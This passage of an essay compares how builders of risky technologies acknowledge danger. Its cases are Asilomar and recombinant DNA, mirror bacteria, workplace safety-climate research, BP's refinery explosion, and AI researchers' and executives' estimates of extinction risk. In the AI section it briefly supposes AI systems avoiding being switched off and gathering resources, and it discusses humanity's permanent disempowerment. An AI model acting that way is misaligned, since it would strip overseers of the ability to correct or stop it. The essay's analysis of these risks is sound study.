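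Meanwhile, the technique became the basis of an industry. Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976, and its shares doubled in value on their first day of trading in October 1980. By then, the NIH was funding more than 1,000 recombinant DNA projects.

Recombinant DNA is good evidence that acknowledging a danger leads to safeguards, since scientists adopted them within two years without an accident or a regulator to force them. But the absence of accidents is poor evidence that the safeguards worked, because most of the experiments would probably have been harmless anyway. In the invented example of 1,000 alarms, recombinant DNA looks like one of the 70 unreal dangers that experts took seriously. The exceptions are the experiments with toxins and dangerous germs. Scientists never did those freely, so their safe record may owe more to caution.

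### What the alarm cost

Watson soon regretted signing the letter. At Asilomar, as he told Web of Stories, he argued that "when you have no quantitative estimate of the risk, you shouldn't regulate", because the benefits were clear. In 1977 he called the affair "hopelessly overblown" and compared it to the rush to build fallout shelters in the early 1960s.

Delay can also lead to deaths. At an earlier meeting on laboratory safety, in 1973, Francis Black of Yale warned that precautions would reduce the number of research grants and postpone the control of cancer, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. He thought scientists who believed in the goal of controlling cancer should accept some risk.

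Estimates of the delay are fairly modest. Watson, a critic of the precautions, told the DNA Learning Center in an interview that there was "a couple of year delay", during which he thought about regulations instead of science. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who defended the precautions, served three terms on the NIH's advisory committee and wrote the foreword to the memoir of Donald Fredrickson, the NIH's director at the time. Walters thought Asilomar and the committee had set research back by two or three years at most. The two estimates roughly agree, though neither man explains how he reached his figure.

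Raising the alarm had other drawbacks besides delay. Fredrickson spent at least half his time on recombinant DNA from 1976 to 1978. In 1977 members of Congress introduced 16 bills on the subject, and one proposal included fines of up to $50,000 and prison. None of the bills reached a vote of the full House or Senate, but Berg travelled the country arguing against such laws and told a senator that the experience had become "nightmarish and disastrous". Builders have reason to fear that candour will invite regulation.

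Walters replies to Watson that nobody in 1973 or 1975 had a firm basis for estimating the harm. Scientists already knew that infectious microbes and tumour viruses could endanger laboratory workers, so he considers the caution prudent even though the danger proved small. How prudent it was depends on how much harm a disaster could have done. Suppose a pause means losing two years of a technology's benefits. If a disaster would do harm equal to losing 1,000 years of those benefits, the pause is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than 0.2 percentage points. If the harm would equal only 50 years of benefits, the pause has to lower the chance by more than 4 points.

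Watson's rule also resembles the Kehoe rule for leaded petrol, which required proof of harm before any restriction. Following that rule for recombinant DNA would have saved a couple of years and probably hurt few people, but following it for lead damaged a generation of children. People who have to decide before they have the evidence don't know which case they face.

They can, however, limit the harm from a mistaken alarm. The Asilomar statement said that precautions should be strictest at the start and change as knowledge improved, but the 1976 guidelines contained no clear procedure for changing them. Walters thinks this omission did more damage than the guidelines' initial strictness. Fredrickson says the restrictions also "paradoxically hobbled" efforts to measure the risks. The polyoma experiment, for example, had to take place in a P4 laboratory. Precautions that exempt research into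 whether they are needed would avoid some of this delay.

After December 1978 anyone could propose changes to the NIH guidelines, and the NIH revised them about every three months. In 1981 David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, proposed making them voluntary. The advisory committee voted 17 to 3 to relax them further but keep them compulsory for institutions that received NIH funding. Unlike Kehoe, these scientists had changed their minds as the evidence came in, though by then the change also suited them.

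### What the meeting left out

The organisers of Asilomar restricted it to accidents. According to the historian Charles Weiner, quoted by the campaign site GMWatch (2025), they excluded "possible abuses of the research" and the question of altering human genes. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) points out that the Biological Weapons Convention took effect a month after the meeting. In June 1982 the NIH's committee decided not to add its own ban on using recombinant DNA for weapons, because it thought the treaty covered this. The Soviet Union had joined the treaty but was secretly using genetic engineering to develop weapons. A laboratory safety meeting could hardly have stopped that, but Asilomar shows that scientists can acknowledge one danger of their work and neglect another.

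The public was also largely absent, apart from 16 journalists. Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers, told the scientists that weighing risks against benefits was "a social decision" they were not competent to make. Many of the scientists feared that outsiders would overreact, and the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, did talk of Frankenstein when Harvard planned a new laboratory. The city paused the riskier experiments and appointed a board of residents who knew nothing about recombinant DNA, including a nurse, an engineer and the owner of a heating-oil business. After more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended letting the research proceed under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions. This was much the same conclusion the experts had reached, though a single board proves little.

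In February 2025 about 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 conference. This time the organisers put biological weapons on the programme, along with artificial intelligence, a field in which some developers now propose slowing their own work. The participants produced 27 "entreaties" on governing biotechnology, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025) reports an open statement in which campaigners challenged the meeting's democratic legitimacy and said scientists must not regulate themselves.

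### Mirror-image bacteria

Many molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. Nearly all natural proteins are made of left-handed building blocks, while DNA and RNA use right-handed ones. Chemists can already make some mirror-image molecules, which are promising as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Some biologists hoped to build a whole bacterium from mirror-image molecules.

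In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, whose molecules are mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that several of them had seen mirror organisms as a long-term goal until their own analysis convinced them of the danger. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might miss a mirror bacterium. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might miss it too. The scientists could not rule out "pervasive lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species" (quoted in Boing Boing's *Here's a great new thing to worry about*, 2024).

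Their proposal is stricter than Asilomar's. According to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, they oppose creating mirror bacteria, even with built-in biological barriers, unless convincing evidence shows that the bacteria would not be unusually dangerous. John Glass, a synthetic biologist at the J. Craig Venter Institute, says in HuffPost Greece's *«Mirror Life»* that no biological containment is absolute.

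The danger is still theoretical. A mirror bacterium would find fewer nutrients it could use. British government advisers have noted that its reversed structure might also make it worse at infecting ordinary cells, according to the Russian-language site kz24.news. Researchers can study how immune systems respond to mirror molecules, but they would have to make a mirror bacterium before they could repeat the polyoma experiment with one.

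If the warning turned out to be a false alarm, little would be lost for now, because the scientists thought in 2024 that such a bacterium was at least a decade away, and they want work on mirror molecules to continue. According to the same site, in 2026 a scientific board advising the UN Secretary-General also warned of possible catastrophe, the research institute RAND proposed a strategy in July for preventing anyone from creating mirror life, and specialists met in Singapore in September to discuss it.

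Enforcement will probably be harder than it was in the 1970s, when the NIH and other federal agencies paid for most recombinant DNA research and could withdraw grants. By 1995, according to figures Walters cites, American industry was spending $18.6 billion a year on health research and the federal government $13.4 billion. Proposals for governing mirror life therefore cover not only research funding but also orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, since checks on those orders would also apply to privately funded laboratories.

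## Measured attitudes and accident rates at work

The six cases so far are all well known, mostly because something went badly wrong. Psychologists who study ordinary workplaces can avoid this bias by comparing many teams, including those that had no accidents. Since 1980 they have often compared them on safety climate, meaning how seriously workers think their managers take safety.

### What the questionnaires ask

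A typical questionnaire, from Zohar and Luria (2005), has 16 statements about a worker's direct supervisor, such as "Insists we wear our protective equipment even if it is uncomfortable". Workers rate each statement from 1 (completely disagree) to 5 (completely agree). Researchers average the answers within a team, usually after checking that its members broadly agree, and compare the averages with the teams' injuries.

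Dov Zohar, a psychologist at the Technion in Israel, thinks workers learn most about their managers' priorities when safety conflicts with speed. Nearly every company has a policy that puts safety first, so workers learn little from the policy and more from what their supervisor says when an order is late.

Safety climate measures priorities, not beliefs about danger. A supervisor who privately thinks goggles are pointless may still insist on them because the rules require them, and another who knows a job is dangerous may still rush it. Managers who dismiss a danger have less reason to put safety first, so denial should tend to worsen the climate, but a bad climate can have other causes.

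### How closely climate and injuries are related

Cooper and Phillips (2004), in *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship*, wrote that researchers had struggled for 25 years to show any link between safety climate and actual safety performance. Many studies covered only a few dozen teams, too few to detect a modest effect. Researchers have since combined them in meta-analyses. Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues (2009), in *Workplace Safety*, drew on 90 studies. Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, separated studies that counted injuries before the climate questionnaire from those that counted them afterwards.

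A negative correlation means a better climate goes with fewer injuries. The figures below are corrected for the unreliability of the questionnaires. The last column converts each correlation into the share of those with an above-average climate who would have fewer injuries than average. That share would be 50% if climate and injuries were unrelated. These percentages are rough because they assume that injuries follow a bell curve.

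| What the researchers compared | Samples | Correlation | Better climate and fewer injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual workers' views and injuries (Christian and colleagues) | 27 | −0.14 | 54% |
| Groups' shared views and injuries (Christian and colleagues) | 13 | −0.39 | 63% |
| Groups' shared views and later injuries (Beus and colleagues) | 11 | −0.24 | 58% |
| Groups' earlier injuries and shared views (Beus and colleagues) | 10 | −0.29 | 59% |
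| Management's perceived commitment and later injuries (Beus and colleagues) | 10 | −0.30 | 60% |

Climate scores predict injuries, but only modestly. A manager who used them to guess which half of the teams would have more injuries the following year would be right about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If improving the climate reduces injuries, doing so could still prevent many of them in a large company.

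The correlation is weaker for individuals, probably because whether a particular worker gets hurt in a given year is largely luck, which partly averages out across a group. However, the group figures come from much less data. The 13 samples behind the correlation of −0.39 contain only 421 groups.

Workers' perceptions of management's commitment to safety predicted later injuries more consistently than the other aspects of safety climate that Beus and colleagues examined. This is the closest these studies come to measuring builders' attitudes, though it relies on workers' views of them.

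A larger meta-analysis by Jennifer Nahrgang and colleagues (2011) covered 203 samples and about 186,000 workers. They found that, among working conditions that help workers, a supportive environment, which included safety climate, was the most consistently associated with safety across industries. He et al. (2019), in *How is safety climate formed*, cite these meta-analyses when they call climate a robust predictor of safety. "Robust" is fair in the sense that the relationship keeps appearing, but the relationship is not strong.

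### Whether a bad climate causes injuries

Injuries can also worsen the safety climate. Workers who have seen a colleague lose a finger may conclude that their managers don't care about safety. The obvious way to avoid this problem is to measure climate first and count injuries afterwards. Sharon Clarke, in a 2006 meta-analysis, found a correlation of −0.33 in studies that did this and −0.22 in studies that counted earlier accidents. Beus and colleagues, who looked at groups separately from individuals, found a weaker correlation in the first kind of study (−0.24) than in the second (−0.29). Both effects are probably real, but the margins of error on those last two figures overlap almost completely, so it is unclear which effect is larger.

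Measuring safety climate before injuries is not enough to show that a poor climate causes them, because some jobs stay dangerous. A logging crew may have had many injuries last year, rate its climate badly as a result, and have many more next year simply because logging is dangerous. Some questionnaires add to this problem by asking workers how risky their job is. Beus and colleagues found that such questions inflated the correlation with earlier injuries. The studies that predicted later injuries used few such questions, so their correlation of −0.24 is less likely to be inflated in this way.

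Beus and colleagues also found that safety climate predicted later injuries less well when researchers counted injuries over a longer period. Luck affects a longer count less, so the relationship should have been stronger if it were due entirely to permanent differences between jobs. Because safety climate can change from month to month, the weaker relationship is some evidence that climate itself affects injuries, but it comes from only 11 samples.

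The correlation could also be distorted because the same people often report both climate and injuries. A worker who resents his boss may rate the boss poorly and remember more of his injuries, which would create a correlation between the two answers. Christian and colleagues checked this by separating studies that used medical or official records from studies that relied on workers' memories. For groups, the correlation was −0.42 with records and −0.21 with memories, although only two samples used memories. For individuals, it was −0.20 with records and −0.13 with memories. If the relationship came mainly from people's moods, it should have been weaker with records.

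Official records can undercount injuries, because workers may not report them if they fear punishment or the loss of a bonus. Tahira Probst and colleagues (2008) compared construction companies' official injury records with those in a separate medical system. Companies with a good safety climate left out 47% of the injuries they should have recorded, and companies with a poor climate left out 81%. At those rates, a company with a poor climate and 100 injuries would record 19, while one with a good climate and 50 injuries would record about 27, so the safer company would look more dangerous. Studies that use company records therefore probably understate how much climate matters.

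### Telling supervisors what their workers heard

Experiments deal with most of these problems because researchers change managers' behaviour themselves and compare the results with a group they left alone. Zohar and Polachek's *Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication as Leverage for Safety Climate* (2014) describes an experiment at a factory that made steel and aluminium sections for large structures and had 364 production workers in 26 teams. The researchers randomly assigned 13 supervisors to receive feedback and 13 to receive none. One supervisor who was about to retire refused, so the researchers swapped that team with another.

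Students phoned seven to nine workers in each team and asked whether, in their most recent conversation, the supervisor had made them feel that he cared about their safety, and whether he had talked about timetables and pushing forward. Each supervisor in the feedback group then met a graduate student for 30 to 45 minutes, saw a chart of his workers' answers, and chose targets for the next round. They met again six weeks later. The graduate students had only about an hour's training and gave no advice about what the targets should be.

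| Average score | Feedback group, before and after | Comparison group, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Safety climate (1 to 5) | 3.32 → 3.93 | 3.19 → 3.29 |
| Safe behaviour, as workers reported it (1 to 5) | 2.81 → 3.20 | 2.75 → 2.93 |
| Protection against hazards, as inspectors rated it (1 to 10) | 6.01 → 7.79 | 6.23 → 6.09 |

The inspectors' ratings are the best evidence in the experiment. Two outside consultants walked round every team's area and checked things like fire risks, electrical hazards and protective equipment. They did not know which supervisors had received feedback, and they rated only hazards that the teams could control. Two short conversations with each supervisor therefore seem to have led to actual safeguards as well as better questionnaire answers.

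Workers in the feedback group also heard less about speed and reported a lighter workload. The supervisors had changed the balance between safety and production, which might have reduced the company's output, but Zohar and Polachek did not measure it. They did not measure injuries either, and they cancelled a follow-up planned for a year later because the company changed owners. The paper also gives an average of 0.77 for messages about teamwork on a scale that starts at 1, so either the reported scale or the reported scores must be wrong. The main results do not depend on that figure, but the error is a reason to repeat the experiment.

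Earlier experiments did measure injuries. In *Modifying supervisory practices to improve subunit safety* (2002), Zohar gave supervisors weekly feedback on how often they talked to workers about safety. The supervisors' managers received the same information and used it to stress that safety had priority. Minor injuries fell and more workers wore earplugs. Supervisors in the comparison groups behaved much as before. *Managerial support and feedback consequences on behavioral safety maintenance* reports that Zohar and Luria later obtained similar results at an oil refinery and two food factories.

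Fewer recorded injuries could mean that workers had become reluctant to report injuries to supervisors who now cared about the numbers, but that doesn't explain the use of earplugs as well. Reassuringly, other researchers have also changed safety climate. Bronkhorst, Tummers and Steijn (2018), in *Improving safety climate and behavior through a multifaceted intervention*, studied 520 health-care workers in five organisations. The group that received their programme ended with a better climate and safer behaviour than the comparison group, though the two had started at the same level.

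These experiments are better evidence of cause and effect than the famous cases. They also partly fit Bénabou's prediction that beliefs pass down from leaders, although workers may only have learned what their supervisors would reward. But the supervisors probably knew already that a factory full of heavy metal could hurt people, and learned that they had not been talking as if it mattered. Nobody persuaded them that the work was more dangerous than they had thought. The experiments therefore show that giving a known danger more attention leads to safeguards, but not what happens when someone stops denying a danger.

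### Few injuries before an explosion

Preventing small injuries doesn't necessarily prevent disasters, though safety managers have often assumed it does. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, estimated in 1931 that for every serious injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. If all of these had the same causes, a factory with few minor injuries would also be unlikely to explode. But gloves and handrails, which prevent minor injuries, don't stop a tank from overflowing. Preventing fires and explosions depends on keeping dangerous substances inside the equipment, which engineers call process safety. That requires working alarms, sound pipes and people who understand the plant.

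BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, is the best-known example of the difference. On 23 March 2005, workers restarting part of the refinery overfilled a tower with flammable liquid while a faulty instrument showed the level falling. The liquid escaped through an old vent that had no flare to burn it off, and the vapour exploded. The explosion killed 15 contractors in or near temporary trailers that managers had placed nearby, and injured about 180 others.

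The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated, found that the refinery's injury rate in 2004 was one of the lowest in its history. Three people died in accidents there that year, but the rate counts a death the same as a cut that needs stitches. A panel under former Secretary of State James Baker reported in 2007 that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence that its American refineries were controlling the risk of major accidents.

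BP's executives may have sincerely believed this, but they had reason to know better. British regulators had warned about the same confusion after three accidents at the company's Grangemouth complex in Scotland in 2000. The injury figures did not justify confidence about explosions, and by 2005 relying on them for that confidence was risk denial.

A survey of the workforce gave a much better warning. In late 2004 the refinery's manager hired consultants, who questioned more than 1,000 people. They reported in January 2005 that many workers feared a catastrophe and thought production and budgets came before safety. Local managers were already telling staff that the refinery was not a safe place to work, but they had too little control over the money needed to reduce the danger. BP's executives had asked its refineries to cut their budgets by 25% for 2005, and the survey did not lead to repairs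 that would have prevented the explosion two months later.

Like the Texas City refinery, the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had a low injury rate before it exploded in 2010, killing 11 workers. Managers from BP and the rig's owner, Transocean, were on board that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury serious enough to make anyone miss a day's work. These disasters show that a workplace with few injuries can still have a high risk of catastrophe, but they don't show how often this happens, and many refineries with few injuries never explode.

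It is also hard to test whether a good climate prevents catastrophes. In an invented example, a plant with a poor climate has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a major explosion each year, and a good climate halves that chance. Researchers who followed 500 plants of each kind for 20 years could expect about 10 explosions in the poor-climate group and 5 in the good-climate group. Even if climate made no difference, at least 10 of 15 explosions would occur in the poor-climate group about 15% of the time by chance. By contrast, Zohar could detect a change in minor injuries within months.

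Researchers can learn more from smaller failures that share causes with a catastrophe. In *Leading and lagging*, Payne, Bergman and colleagues (2010) studied how workers' views of process safety relate to process incidents rather than ordinary injuries. Managers can similarly count leaks, ignored alarms and overdue inspections. At Texas City, operators had let the liquid rise too high in the same tower during most start-ups over the previous five years. Those start-ups injured nobody, so they did not affect the refinery's injury rate.

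## What AI's builders say about its dangers

AI researchers have answered surveys about how dangerous the technology is. These surveys come closer to measuring denial itself than safety climate questionnaires, which cover workers' views of their managers' priorities. The results suggest that few researchers rule out a catastrophe, but that most worry more about other things.

### What researchers tell surveys

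AI Impacts, a research group, has run the best-known survey four times since 2016. It sent out the latest edition in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) notes in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that 1,580 researchers took part, most of them academics with no company affiliation. In one question, AI Impacts asked for the probability that future advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

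The 2023 answers below come from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), and the 2024 answers come from SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. The 2023 response rate comes from AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to this question | 1,321 | 1,489 |
| Median | 5% | 10% |
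| Mean | 16.2% | 18% |
| Response rate for the whole survey | 15% | about 10% |

The median doubled, but the mean hardly moved. People tend to answer in round numbers like 5% and 10%, so a small shift in opinion could have doubled the median. The answers also vary widely. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania puts the 2024 lower quartile at 1% and the upper quartile at 25%, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything. Researchers agreed more about what to do, with 72% wanting AI safety research to have a higher priority.

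Worried researchers may have been more likely to reply. If they were twice as likely as everyone else, about a third of the researchers AI Impacts contacted would put the chance at 10% or more, compared with half of those who replied, but a third is still a large share. Even the quarter who answered 1% or less were not necessarily dismissing the danger. NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew of seven at about 1%.

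The question sets no deadline and leaves unclear whether respondents should assume that people will take precautions. Commenters on Hanania's essay pointed out that some optimists may expect governments to restrict AI before it can do much harm. A researcher who answered on that basis would not be in denial. Schubert noticed the same ambiguity in other predictions of disaster. When an audience at Harvard answered a version with the word "unimpeded" added, the median answer fell between 40% and 60%. Most of the difference from the researchers' answers probably comes from who chose to attend an event about existential risk.

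Some critics object to asking for a probability at all. Knowing how to build AI doesn't make someone good at forecasting its effect on humanity, and AI Impacts has a long-standing interest in existential risk, which may have influenced its questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes headlines that reported the 2023 median as a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity, omitting that the question also covered humans losing control without dying.

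A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers an open question instead: "What worries you most about AI?" Existential risk was not the main answer, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. This is compatible with the AI Impacts results, because someone who sees a 5% chance of extinction may still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening.

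Unfamiliarity with the arguments may explain some of the disagreement. Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, of whom 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. The least worried experts tended to know the fewest such ideas. Perhaps they would worry more if they studied the arguments, or perhaps they never studied them because they already thought the danger wasn't real.

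Researchers at the leading companies do not seem more dismissive of AI's risks than academics. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 prominent researchers from AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. Twenty-five people can't represent the field, but the pattern resembles NASA's, where the engineers closest to the hardware gave higher estimates of the risk than their managers.

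### What the two sides disagree about

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the source of such disagreements in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast. They used several large language models to break each guest's argument into facts, forecasts, definitions, beliefs about causes, and values. Of 209 conclusions about existential risk, 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral.

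The researchers then paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones from other guests. On existential risk, 82% of the pairs contradicted each other, compared with 37% on jobs and 26% on human relationships. The disagreements about existential risk were mostly over forecasts and causes, and rarely over values or the current state of the technology.

Yann LeCun, one of the inventors of modern AI, and Roman Yampolskiy, whose definition of AI risk denial appeared earlier, both consider human extinction unacceptable but disagree about whether developers can control AI. LeCun expects people to have AI assistants that block manipulation by other AI systems, much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. He also expects breakthroughs to spread too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting advantage, and concludes that developers can manage the dangers by improving AI gradually. Yampolskiy argues that permanent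 control would require software that stays free of bugs indefinitely, even while it rewrites itself, and that nobody has ever written such software.

LeCun is optimistic because he expects people to build defences against the danger. His optimism could do harm if it convinced them that those defences were unnecessary.

The podcast's host chose the guests, so the balance of 87 to 106 is weak evidence of the views of builders in general. The language models also had to fill in unstated premises for about three-quarters of the conclusions, although two people checked their work on 30 speakers. If the main finding is right, evidence could in principle settle much of the argument. However, LeCun and Yampolskiy also disagree about whether people could recover from a failure, and the most decisive test of that question would be an unrecoverable failure.

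### Zero per cent by 2030

Public argument among AI's builders became much sharper in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic. He had also worked at its rival OpenAI. In the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), he accuses both companies of downplaying the power of what they are building and says AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the decade ends. Evan Hubinger, who still worked on safety at Anthropic, agreed about the danger and put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years above 10%.

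On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay arguing for pacing, or deliberately slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the idea. Amodei also told CBS News that month that the industry had "lied" about risks. If he was right, some of the industry's earlier reassurances were strategic denial. On 30 November Amodei published another essay, and Altman published one with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

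Jensen Huang, who led the chip maker Nvidia until he resigned on 12 November, said there was "a 0% chance" of the world ending by 2030, according to *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026). Huang accepted that concerns about AI safety were legitimate. He thought companies should treat safety as an engineering problem, stop to fix any product they found to be unsafe, and answer for failures under existing law.

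Taken literally, zero is a bolder estimate than the 1 in 100,000 that NASA's managers gave for the Shuttle, but in conversation people usually use it to mean "negligible". Huang was also answering a narrower question than Hubinger, whose estimate covered the ten years to 2036. Still, if Hubinger's 10% were spread evenly over that period, about 4 percentage points would fall before the end of 2030, so they did disagree. No evidence about systems that don't exist yet could justify certainty in either direction. Huang's claim would have been easier to defend if he had said that the danger was unproven.

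Relying on existing law works best when a company can pay for the damage it does. Fear of lawsuits helped persuade the scientists at Asilomar to accept precautions. But no award against a few executives could have paid for the damage from the Fukushima accident, and nobody could sue after a disaster that killed everyone.

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, trusted customers more than courts to keep AI companies in check. He argued that companies already have a strong incentive to make AI agents obedient because people won't want agents that don't do what they ask. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* that he also pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse agent over safety and security concerns without asking its rivals to wait. He said Meta was using most of its computing power to serve people instead of racing to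 build AI that improves itself.

This argument is strong for faults that customers notice and dislike, but weaker for dangers that fall on other people. Leaded petrol gave drivers a smoother engine, while the lead harmed children. An AI agent could likewise do exactly what its owner asked and hurt someone else. Customers may also notice a fault too late, as with the 737 MAX, whose pilots learned about MCAS only after a crash.

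LeCun, who now runs an AI company worth $3 billion, also says he isn't worried. The builders who saw least need for a slowdown had different reasons for thinking AI would be safe. Huang relied on engineers and the courts, Zuckerberg on the market, and LeCun on gradual development and countermeasures.

### Fear and enthusiasm together

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei predicted that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five or ten. He thought most people underestimated both the possible benefits and the risks, and he gave the benefits as a reason for working on the risks, which he saw as the main obstacle to a very good future. In 2025 he put the chance that things would go "really, really badly" at 25%, according to Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?*

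At a conference in September 2026, Amodei argued that people would lose less by slowing down than they feared, because companies were using perhaps 5% or 10% of the value that existing AI could provide. He gave no source for the figure. He also said that when one company has an accident, the others should examine their own records instead of attacking it. American nuclear companies took a similar attitude after Three Mile Island.

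Many researchers are both hopeful and afraid. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a smaller survey of 103 researchers in October 2026. In it, 48.5% expected AI's long-run effects to be good, and about 64% found it at least somewhat plausible that self-improving AI would become a major risk to humanity within five years. These shares add up to about 112%, so at least 12% of the researchers must have held both views.

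In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, agreed with other enthusiasts that technology had done enormous good and that delaying it was usually a mistake. But he thought AI might be an exception, because it could create minds more capable than ours. He proposed speeding up technologies that help people defend themselves, such as vaccines, air filters and secure software, ahead of those that make attacks easier. In a later essay, he suggested preparing a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment.

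The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, rejected this kind of caution in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He described "existential risk" and "risk management" as names for a long campaign to demoralise people about technology. He argued that slowing AI would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, and called such deaths "a form of murder".

Andreessen's point about delay is serious because AI could save many lives. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI prevented a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 6 million more deaths. Even so, a year's delay would save lives on average if it lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by more than about 0.08 percentage points, counting only the 8 billion or so people alive today.

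For someone who puts that chance at 10%, a year's delay is justified even if it removes only a hundredth of the danger, while someone who puts it at zero sees nothing to gain from waiting. A supporter of AI who takes the danger seriously may therefore want to slow down to save lives, which is also why Andreessen wants to hurry. They would still have to show that the extra time would reduce the danger, which it might not if less careful developers used it to catch up.

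### Which builders go ahead

Confident builders can be common even without self-deception. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explain why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). When several people can each take an action without the others' consent, and they judge it differently, the most optimistic person's judgement determines whether it happens.

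Suppose a technology is too dangerous to be worth building, and any one firm that studies it has a 15% chance of mistakenly concluding that it is worth building. With one firm, the chance that somebody builds it is 15%. With five firms whose mistakes are independent, the chance is 56%, and with ten it is 80%. In practice, firms read the same research and hire from each other, so they often make the same mistakes, and each added firm raises the chance by less.

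This selection also makes the builders look more confident than the rest of the field. If only the least worried quarter of the researchers in the 2024 survey were willing to build advanced AI, every builder would put the risk at 1% or less, although the typical researcher had said 10%. The builders' agreement would be poor evidence of safety. Bostrom and his colleagues recommend that each person deciding whether to build give weight to what the others decided. A builder who sees that most of his equally well-informed colleagues have declined should consider that they may know something he doesn't.

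Several of the leading AI companies were started by people who feared the technology. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic said they wanted to develop AI in a way that avoided catastrophe. In February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

These founders presumably reasoned, as Musk did, that AI would come with or without them. A group will take part if it thinks doing so lowers the chance of catastrophe from 30% to 25%, and the size of the danger will seem like a reason to hurry. The selection argument then applies to the group's estimate of how much difference it makes, so the firms that enter will tend to be those that most overestimate how much safer they are than their rivals.

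Some of their employees reason in the same way. Palisade Research, a non-profit, has published interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he calls "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*). He says he would leave if he didn't believe his work reduced the risk. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance at about 50%. He thinks the companies exaggerate how much they need to coordinate, since any of them could stop on its own. Palisade admits that these people are not a representative sample. It found them through its own contacts, and many worked on safety.

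A founder's fear of AI may not shape what the company does. In 2017 Amodei, then at OpenAI, hired Page Hedley as an adviser on policy and ethics. Hedley proposed a coalition of AI companies that might prevent a dangerous race. Alexander quotes a New Yorker article in which Hedley recalls that Brockman kept returning to how to raise money and win. This is one side's recollection, but it shows how a company can acknowledge a danger in its mission while its managers disagree about whether to act on it.

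### Whether the warnings are marketing

Huang thought that people who warned of the end of the world while building the technology must have "ulterior reasons". Critics have suggested three: the warnings make the product sound powerful enough to be worth buying, they distract from the harms AI does now, and they may frighten governments into passing rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow.

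Alexander thinks all of these theories are clearly false, partly because researchers without a company to promote are worried too. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, both began campaigning about the danger in 2023. Amodei was already discussing the risk that superintelligent AI might destroy humanity in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he did not work in the technology industry. In a 2017 interview he worried that companies would race each other and neglect safety, and he described much the same worry in 2026.

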